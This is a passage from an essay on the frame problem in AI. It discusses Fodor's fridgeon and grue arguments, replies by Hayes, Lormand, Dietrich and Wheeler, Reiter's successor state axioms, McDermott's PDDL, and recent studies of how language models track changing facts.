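Sperber and Wilson suggest a reason. They doubt that people ever use all the relevant evidence they have. Their example is someone who decides to cook osso buco for Granny because she likes Italian food, raves about a restaurant known for the dish and is tired of kedgeree. The cook may also know that Granny once said good veal was impossible to find, but never think of it. Sperber and Wilson propose that the mind weighs the effect a piece of information has on its beliefs against the effort of processing it. Several trains of thought compete for attention, and the mind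 spends more effort on those producing results and drops the others. They grant that such a mind would sometimes give up too early on a thought with great hidden potential. It would have a very slim chance of making a scientific discovery, but they point out that this is true of everyone.

Their proposal gives McDermott's appeal to human error some of the support it needed. But it depends on a memory in which the thoughts that come to mind most easily are usually the useful ones. Sperber and Wilson say they have no theory of memory of their own, and much of what Fodor wanted to know was how memory does this.

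### Fridgeons

In his other argument, Fodor defined a fridgeon as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. When he switches the fridge on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, and when he switches it off, they all stop being one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor was challenging the usual justification for the law of inertia, which is that most things do not change when someone acts. The sleeping-dog strategy relies on the same assumption.

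A program could store 1,000 ordinary facts, including whether the fridge is on, and also whether each of a million particles is a fridgeon. Switching the fridge off would then change 1,000,001 of its 1,001,000 facts, or 99.9 per cent. Without the fridgeon facts, switching it off would change one fact in a thousand. So whether "most things" stay the same depends on which properties we count.

Programmers can deal with this easily. The program can store only the state of the fridge and compute from the definition whether a given particle is a fridgeon, just as it can compute the spoon's location from the cup's. The encyclopedia also says that logic can represent the effect on fridgeons concisely. But Fodor was asking on what principle anyone decides to store the state of the fridge and not the state of the particles.

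The encyclopedia compares this with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. Goodman invented the predicate "grue", which is true of green things before some future time t and of blue things after it. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". But after t, a grue emerald would be blue.

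The same trick works on the law of inertia. An emerald is green now, so by the law it will still be green after t. It is also grue now, so by the law it will still be grue after t, which means it will be blue. Fridgeons only add more changes, but grue makes the law give contradictory predictions. Everyone knows the emerald will stay green, just as everyone knew the gun stayed loaded, but nothing in the law favours green over grue.

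Fodor did not expect anyone to find a general principle for choosing the right vocabulary soon. In a passage that Dietrich and Fields quote, he imagines a notation in which the shortest description of the world is always the best available theory, and says that by the time anyone has one, "most of science will be finished".

McDermott's programs do not have to wait for that. A kitchen robot needs words that work in kitchens, and its designer already has them. Sperber and Wilson also point out a practical difference between good and bad concepts. Refrigerated food keeps longer and tastes different, but nothing further follows from a particle's being a fridgeon, so fridgeons are not worth thinking about. They admit that this test is imperfect, since astrology is full of concepts from which a great deal follows.

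Fodor's argument has more force against the open-ended systems that McCarthy wanted. A fixed vocabulary includes "fridgeon" only if the program's designer adds it, but a program that accepts new fluents from anybody would have to work out for itself that "chipped" belongs in its store of facts and "fridgeon" does not.

### Replies on McDermott's side

Hayes, who had described the original problem with McCarthy, contributed a chapter to the same volume, "What the Frame Problem Is and Isn't". Sperber and Wilson quote his verdict that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". In 1973 Hayes had described the problem as finding adequate "laws of motion", meaning rules for how the world changes from one situation to the next. On that definition, deciding when to stop thinking is a different problem. Hayes was an ally only on this point. A bibliography at Philosophie.ch lists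 his reply to McDermott's "Critique of Pure Reason" under the title "A Critique of Pure Treason".

Haugeland's version of the problem is closer to the original because it is about what actions change. Deise quotes his description of it as the problem of keeping knowledge up to date "when there are side effects". Haugeland thought the challenge was for a system to ignore almost everything it knows without first checking whether each fact matters. Dennett's R2D1 failed at this because it ignored the irrelevant facts one at a time.

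Lormand defended McDermott's position in more detail. He argued in 1990 that Dennett, Haugeland and Fodor had raised three separate puzzles that only superficially resemble AI's frame problem. Dennett's is how to ignore what is obviously irrelevant, Haugeland's is about side effects, and Fodor's is how to avoid "kooky" concepts such as the fridgeon. None is about how to do without frame axioms. Lormand thought that slight variations on familiar AI methods would solve all three. His 1998 encyclopedia entry lists his own work among proposals that rely on heuristic search and on established ideas about memory.

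It is easy to imagine how such methods might work. A program that reasons backwards from its goal of getting the battery out safely may never process any information about the colour of the walls. A program that links each object to its contents can follow the links from the cup to the spoon and ignore everything else. If the philosophers' puzzles require nothing more, AI is innocent of them too, which is a stronger conclusion than Hayes's point about definitions would support. But somebody has to decide which links to put in, and links between containers and contents would not enable a robot to infer from the cold outside that a bomb would freeze and be harmless.

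### A standard no computer could meet

Unlike Lormand and Hayes, Dietrich and Fields thought that the designer's problem and the robot's problem were one problem, viewed from outside the machine and from inside it. They found both views in one 1973 paper, in which Hayes asks for laws of motion and also discusses a child who knows that moving one toy block does not affect the others.

This part of their paper does not help McDermott, whose argument depends on the philosophers discussing a different problem. He can reply that the two views differ in practice. The designer of a STRIPS-style program works out in advance what each action will change, so the program does not have to.

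Dietrich and Fields's treatment of Fodor is more useful to McDermott. On Fodor's theory, central thought takes account of a nonarbitrary sample of all the relevant evidence. Dietrich and Fields object that people can rarely tell what is relevant until afterwards. For example, when biologists rediscovered Mendel's work on heredity in the early twentieth century, they took it for a rival to Darwin's theory rather than a part of it. A system that must not leave out anything relevant would therefore have to examine all the evidence in the universe to confirm one hypothesis. If it takes a shortcut, it may miss something relevant, and then it is only another encapsulated module.

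Dietrich and Fields argue that keeping beliefs up to date is no easier, because people generate most of their beliefs when they need them, such as the belief that there are no horses on the moon. To check every belief against a new one, a mind would first have to generate them all. A real system can only update a few and risk leaving others out of date, which they call "a strategy well-known in AI". They conclude that no computer could meet Fodor's standard. They then argue that no physical system could, including a brain, because quantum mechanics implies that a computer could simulate any measurable behaviour.

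Dietrich and Fields read Fodor very strictly, counting any rule that might miss relevant evidence as a failure. But Fodor asked for a nonarbitrary way to limit the search, and a sensible rule that sometimes fails is not obviously arbitrary. On a looser reading, a computer might meet his standard, but Fodor would then lose his reason for thinking that central thought is beyond the reach of computation. Deise similarly argues that people do not satisfy Fodor's principle of rationality either, and that the principle therefore gives no reason to think their minds are impossible to model. On either reading of Fodor, McDermott is right that a machine can miss things and still be intelligent.

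He gets less help with how a machine could catch most of what matters. Dietrich and Fields suggest a "promiscuous" search, which would compare a new hypothesis with the obviously relevant beliefs and with others that resemble it slightly, perhaps only in their wording. Such a search might find a connection nobody had planned for, like the one between the cold and the bomb. But they call the idea "inchoate" and leave many of the details unspecified.

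## The claim against later logic, planners and language models

McDermott had treated the frame problem as mainly a problem for logicists, but by the early 1990s it had begun to look solvable within logic. If logicists could solve it, programs like STRIPS would lose one of their main advantages over logic-based programs.

### One axiom for each fluent

*The frame problem in the situation calculus* (Reiter, 1991) offered what its subtitle calls "a simple solution (sometimes)". Raymond Reiter had invented default logic in 1980, but his new method needed no defaults. *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite* (Schubert, 1994) credits Haas with first noticing the idea behind it, which is to reason from a change back to its possible causes. If a wall's colour can change only when someone paints or wallpapers it, and nobody has done either, then the colour hasn't changed.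 One such axiom covers every action except painting and wallpapering, including loading guns and moving cups.

Reiter combined such axioms with the usual effect axioms. The result is one "successor state axiom" for each fluent, with this general form:

- Holds(f, Result(a, s)) if and only if a makes f true in s, or Holds(f, s) and a does not make f false in s

For the gun example, the axioms could be these:

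- Holds(Loaded, Result(a, s)) if and only if a = Load, or Holds(Loaded, s) and a is neither Shoot nor Unload
- Holds(Alive, Result(a, s)) if and only if Holds(Alive, s), and it is not the case that both a = Shoot and Holds(Loaded, s)

Someone loads the gun, so it is loaded in S1. Waiting is neither shooting nor unloading, so the gun is still loaded in S2, and the shot kills the victim. The history in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait contradicts the first axiom. This is ordinary deduction, with no abnormalities to minimise.

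Reiter's method also needs fewer axioms, replacing the 40 effect axioms and 960 frame axioms of the hypothetical domain with 20 actions and 50 fluents with just 50 successor state axioms. The system must also be able to tell the 20 actions apart.

### The price of the solution

The solution depends on the words "only if", which are also its weak point, because the axiom for Loaded is true only if its author has thought of everything that can unload a gun. Schubert calls this the "Generalized Completeness Assumption", and he thinks it breaks down in realistically complex domains. In his example, a robot that goes to an object ends up next to it, but this can't be turned into an "if and only if", because the robot may also end up next to other things nearby, depending on its path. Schubert prefers to state the two directions in separate axioms. One gives an action that is sure to put the robot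 next to the object, and the other lists the only ways it could have got there.

The system also has to know which actions took place. Schubert imagines adding a sentence to the story of the gun, saying that another action either did or did not take place between the loading and the firing. The sentence is logically empty, but anyone who heard it would stop being sure that the gun was still loaded. People normally trust a narrator to mention everything that matters, and they draw conclusions from what the narrator leaves out.

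Schubert does not think these assumptions require omniscience. Someone who paints a wall blue can be practically certain of the result, and can revise his axioms if the wall turns green as it dries. But a person has to revise them. If a designer simply adds the fact that moving a block into a pot of paint changes the block's colour, the new fact contradicts the old axiom for colour. A default rule would have allowed the exception. With Reiter's method, the designer adds the fact to the list of effects and derives a new axiom from the list. Because this derivation is mechanical, the method goes some way towards the system McCarthy wanted, which could learn about new actions.

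A short list of axioms can still require long proofs. To find out whether a block is blue after 1,000 actions, a program can use the axiom for colour to replace the question with one about the situation before the last action, and repeat this until it reaches the start. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, therefore credits successor state axioms with solving only the "representational aspect" of the frame problem, and presents his own "state update axioms" as a solution to the remaining "inferential" problem. Programs that use the sleeping-dog strategy do not have this problem.

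According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, actions with uncertain or indirect effects, and continuous change, but the technical problem is "more-or-less solved" and no longer a serious obstacle even for strict logicists. Gryz is sceptical. He quotes Morgenstern's 1996 verdict that the solutions "have all failed in at least one respect", and asks where the thinking machines are if the obstacle has gone. But Morgenstern wrote before most of the work the encyclopedia cites, which dates from 1997 to 2015. There is also no reason to expect a solution to the narrow problem to produce thinking machines, because a robot that knows the walls have kept their colour may still forget the bomb.

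McDermott was too pessimistic about logic, as McCarthy had told him in 1986. But his claim about working programs still holds, because Reiter's axioms give a logicist roughly what a STRIPS designer already had, and they take similar effort to write. Someone still has to list in advance everything that can change each fact.

### McDermott's own planning language

McDermott later helped make the sleeping-dog strategy a standard. In 1998 he chaired the committee that designed the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) so that different planning programs could compete on the same problems. ICAPS's *PDDL2.1*, a page from a later competition, describes PDDL as the standard language for encoding planning domains.

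The manual, Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, states the rule in one sentence: if an action's effects do not mention a predicate, its truth "is assumed unchanged". There are no frame axioms. In PDDL, a designer could define the kitchen robot's action of carrying something like this:

```
(:action carry
  :parameters (?x ?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at robot ?from) (at ?x ?from)
                     (not (= ?from ?to)))
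  :effect (and (at robot ?to) (not (at robot ?from))
               (at ?x ?to) (not (at ?x ?from))
               (forall (?z)
                 (when (in ?z ?x)
                   (and (at ?z ?to) (not (at ?z ?from)))))))
```

Names that begin with a question mark are variables. The robot and the object x have to start in the same place, and afterwards both are in the new place and no longer in the old one. The last three lines move anything inside x along with it, which covers the spoon in the cup. The definition doesn't mention windows or walls, so a planner leaves the facts about them unchanged.

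The manual's example has the same structure. A briefcase at home contains a paycheck, and the owner wants the briefcase and a dictionary at work but the paycheck left at home. A planner can get this right only if its information includes the fact that moving the briefcase moves whatever is inside. Plain STRIPS could not express such a conditional effect, so PDDL removes one of the limitations that critics had complained about. The designer still needs foresight, though. If there is sugar on the spoon, and the designer has recorded it as being on the spoon and not in the cup, the definition above leaves the sugar in the cupboard.

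Ghallab and colleagues also made a distinction similar to McDermott's of 1987. They wanted PDDL to express only the "physics" of a domain, meaning which actions are possible and what they do. They left out "advice", such as which actions to try for which goals, although they knew that most planners would need it. The sleeping-dog rule is part of the physics. Knowing what is worth considering is largely a matter of advice, which they left to whoever builds the planner.

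### Where to stop looking

Fodor thought that leaving the boundary to the builder avoided the question of where to draw it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) answers appeals to human error like McDermott's by arguing that human limits may justify having a boundary but don't determine where it should go.

The encyclopedia separates the question of how a system can keep its reasoning down to a manageable amount from the question of how it can recognise what is relevant at all. Limiting what a system considers is easy, but making it consider the right things is much harder. Suppose a robot has 100,000 beliefs and time to check 100 of them. If it picks 100 at random, it will finish on time, but the chance that it checks the one about the bomb is 0.1 per cent. We can excuse the robot for not checking the other 99,900 because people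 also make mistakes, but that doesn't explain how the belief about the bomb could get into the 100.

McDermott's best reply is to accept this and deny that it is a special problem for AI. Psychologists also have to explain how the right thought comes to mind, and pointing out that people are fallible doesn't explain it. A designer doesn't need a general principle. If the robot stores facts about the wagon together, it will probably find the bomb among the first 100, and if it keeps missing things, the designer can change how it stores them. This may well be enough to build a useful robot, though it would not satisfy Fodor.

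### The regress of contexts

Dreyfus thought rules about relevance would fail for a deeper reason. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, quotes his example of a program that has to recognise two dots in a picture as eyes. To do so, it must already have recognised a face. To recognise the face, it must pick out features such as hair from the shadows and highlights, and those features are relevant only in some broader context, such as a scene in a home, where one expects faces. The program must then recognise that context by its relevant features, attending to the people and not the clouds. If it needs a rule at every stage, and a context to choose each rule, it can never begin.

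Wheeler finds the same regress in rules of thumb. A system that uses them to decide what is relevant must first decide which rule of thumb is relevant. He also considers the reply that people get by with crude shortcuts, which is close to McDermott's appeal to human error, and argues that it fails. If the system has to judge when to use a shortcut, that judgement depends on context, so the system faces the same problem again. If it uses the shortcut everywhere, there is no reason to expect that what it ignores will be irrelevant.

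McDermott could answer that a shortcut used everywhere need not be arbitrary. A smoke alarm responds to one cue without judging the context, and it is useful because its designer chose a cue that usually means fire. Evolution or training could give a mind many such responses, each of which is sometimes wrong. Face-detection software is a counterexample to Dreyfus's own case because it finds eyes in a photograph without first working out whether the scene is domestic. The regress shows that a system can't choose all its rules by applying further rules, but a system already shaped by success and failure doesn't need to choose them that way.

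Wheeler offers a different explanation for why the frame problem had not stopped AI programs from working. He reports the view of several critics that researchers worked in closed worlds, where a designer could list every context and relevant factor beforehand. The designer can then assume that nothing changes unless a rule specifies the change, and the frame problem is "no more than a nuisance". This is a fair description of PDDL, in which a designer declares the predicates in advance. It supports McDermott's account of how the programs worked, but gives no reason to expect the same method to cope with a world where new contexts keep arising.

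Even so, Wheeler does not argue that machines cannot think. For behaviour within a familiar context, he recommends following robot builders who connect sensing directly to action through special-purpose links tuned to the task. For moving between contexts, he proposes systems whose parts continuously influence one another, so that no single part has to decide what is relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Dreyfus was less impressed with the early robots, which in his view responded only to "fixed isolable features" of their surroundings. Both men blamed the frame problem on AI's reliance on stored representations. If they were right, the problem arises from one approach to AI, the one McDermott was defending.

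### The charge of begging the question

Dietrich and Fields argued in 1995 that no computer could meet Fodor's standard. In *When Science Confronts Philosophy*, Dietrich (2020) compares the frame problem with Zeno's paradoxes and with scepticism about knowledge. He argues that in each case scientists claim to have solved a philosophical problem by assuming what the philosopher had called into question.

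Dietrich gives the example of putting a pot of water on a stove. Anyone who does this should realise that the handle of the lid will get hot, but need not think about how many tyres their car has. It is less clear whether they should think about the temperature of Antarctica, since burning fuel contributes very slightly to warming it. He says that AI researchers wanted a principle of inertia that would work for every task, and that there can't be one, because nobody can know in advance everything that is relevant to a change. The logical solutions restrict the problem until it is manageable. Dietrich calls them "a finely crafted way to avoid the problem", and takes "more or less solved" to mean unsolved.

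Dietrich names Hayes and the encyclopedia's author, Murray Shanahan, but not McDermott, who has a good defence against the charge of begging the question, or assuming the answer to it. McDermott claimed that the philosophers' question was different from the one about frame axioms, and that programs could work without an answer to it. He did not claim to have answered it, and the charge would apply only if he had offered the sleeping-dog strategy as a theory of relevance.

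Dietrich is a philosopher who thinks the frame problem is insoluble, but his account of human behaviour also helps McDermott. Dietrich writes that people can't go through all their beliefs after every change, so they update the ones that seem obviously relevant and ignore the rest, which is why they lose their keys. This is very nearly the sleeping-dog strategy, together with McDermott's point about human error.

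Fodor and McDermott disagreed about whether AI could succeed, not only about definitions. Dietrich quotes Fodor's 1987 argument that AI needs a solution to the frame problem, that nobody knows how to solve it, and that this is why, "though science works, AI doesn't". McDermott thought AI could proceed without a solution. Language models provide a new test of this disagreement because they pick out relevant information though nobody has given them a theory of relevance.

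### Ten facts about a city

Language models are also a new case for McDermott's argument, because a language model by itself has no store of facts like a STRIPS-style program's. It produces an answer from the text it is given and numerical parameters set in training. If one sentence puts the cup in the cupboard and a later one describes the robot carrying it to the table, both remain in the text, and the model has to infer which location is current. A programmer can connect the model to a separate store, but the model by itself lacks the protection from the frame problem that McDermott's programs had.

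Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested 13 models, one of which was a compressed version of another. The prompt asked each model to imagine being a city guide and listed ten facts. Some could affect a journey, such as a broken-down car, an apartment building about to collapse and train delays. Others probably could not, such as mimosa in bloom and free ice cream at a shopping mall. A visitor wanted to go to the library, and the model had to say which facts mattered and suggest a route. The prompt then added that there was construction on the way, that the path near the café was closed, and that the visitor also wanted to take a train to a museum.

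Each model answered five times without seeing any worked examples. ChatGPT-4o graded the answers out of 60 on six criteria, including how well the model selected relevant information and adapted to the new facts. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, ChatGPT-4o 47.0, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The other models all had under 4 billion parameters. None of them averaged more than 28, and Microsoft's Phi-1 scored zero every time.

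This is an easy test of the relevance problem, because a person had already reduced the world to ten facts, while Dennett's second robot had to find the bomb among everything it knew. The models did have to supply some knowledge themselves, such as that a collapsing building can block a street. But the prompt included no map, so there was no correct route to compare the answers with. One of the tested models also graded the answers. Oka replaced the models' names with numbers, but acknowledges that the grading needs checking against human judges. The scores support the modest conclusion that the larger models could sort a short list sensibly and revise their plans when the facts changed.

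### Facts that change when they shouldn't

In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) tested something much closer to the original frame problem. Each question describes a starting situation in a simple world of blocks, crates or trucks, gives a sequence of up to 19 actions, and asks what is true at the end. Their method, ProRAC, uses a language model for every step. The model first extracts the starting state, the actions and the question. A separate call then carries out each action and writes out the new state of every object. Finally, the model compares the last state with the question. The prompts describe in English what each action requires and does, much as a PDDL definition would.

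Wu and Liu used GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. On one set of short block problems, all three got every answer right with ProRAC. The results were more mixed on a harder set. These are the percentages of correct answers to questions about the whole state in three of its settings, first when the model simply answered the question and then with ProRAC:

| Model | Depots: direct | Depots: ProRAC | Mystery: direct | Mystery: ProRAC | Visitall: direct | Visitall: ProRAC |
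|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 94.7 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 80.0 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.6 | 65.8 | 58.6 | 58.6 | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3 | 81.6 | 75.9 | 100 | 73.3 | 69.2 |

Working through the actions one at a time usually helped the two larger models, but not in Visitall. Wu and Liu suspect that Visitall's long list of connections between places made it hard for the models to extract and update the state. They also corrected the wrong answers they noticed in the benchmark's answer key, but others may remain, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

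Sometimes a model changed the state of an object that the action did not affect, or failed to change one that it did, and Wu and Liu connect these errors with the frame problem. In other cases a model missed an indirect effect, as in the example of the spoon in the cup. When a block came off the top of another, for instance, the model failed to record that the lower block now had nothing on it. Wu and Liu do not report how often each kind of error occurred.

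A program using the sleeping-dog strategy can make the mistake about the lower block if its designer forgot to list that effect. It can't accidentally change the state of an unrelated object, because it leaves that object's state alone. In ProRAC, by contrast, the model rewrites every object's state after every action. Suppose there are 50 facts and 19 actions, and the model copies each fact correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. Over the 950 copies, the chance that it makes no mistake is only about 39 per cent. The obvious remedy is to follow McDermott and have the model report only what each action changes, while an ordinary program keeps the other facts.

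GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 date from 2024, and stronger models have since replaced them, so neither study shows how often the best systems of late 2026 make such mistakes. But Wu and Liu's results do show that a program that isn't trying to prove anything in logic can still have trouble keeping facts unchanged. McDermott's defence of AI on this point applies to programs with a store of facts, so it covers a language model only if the model has one.
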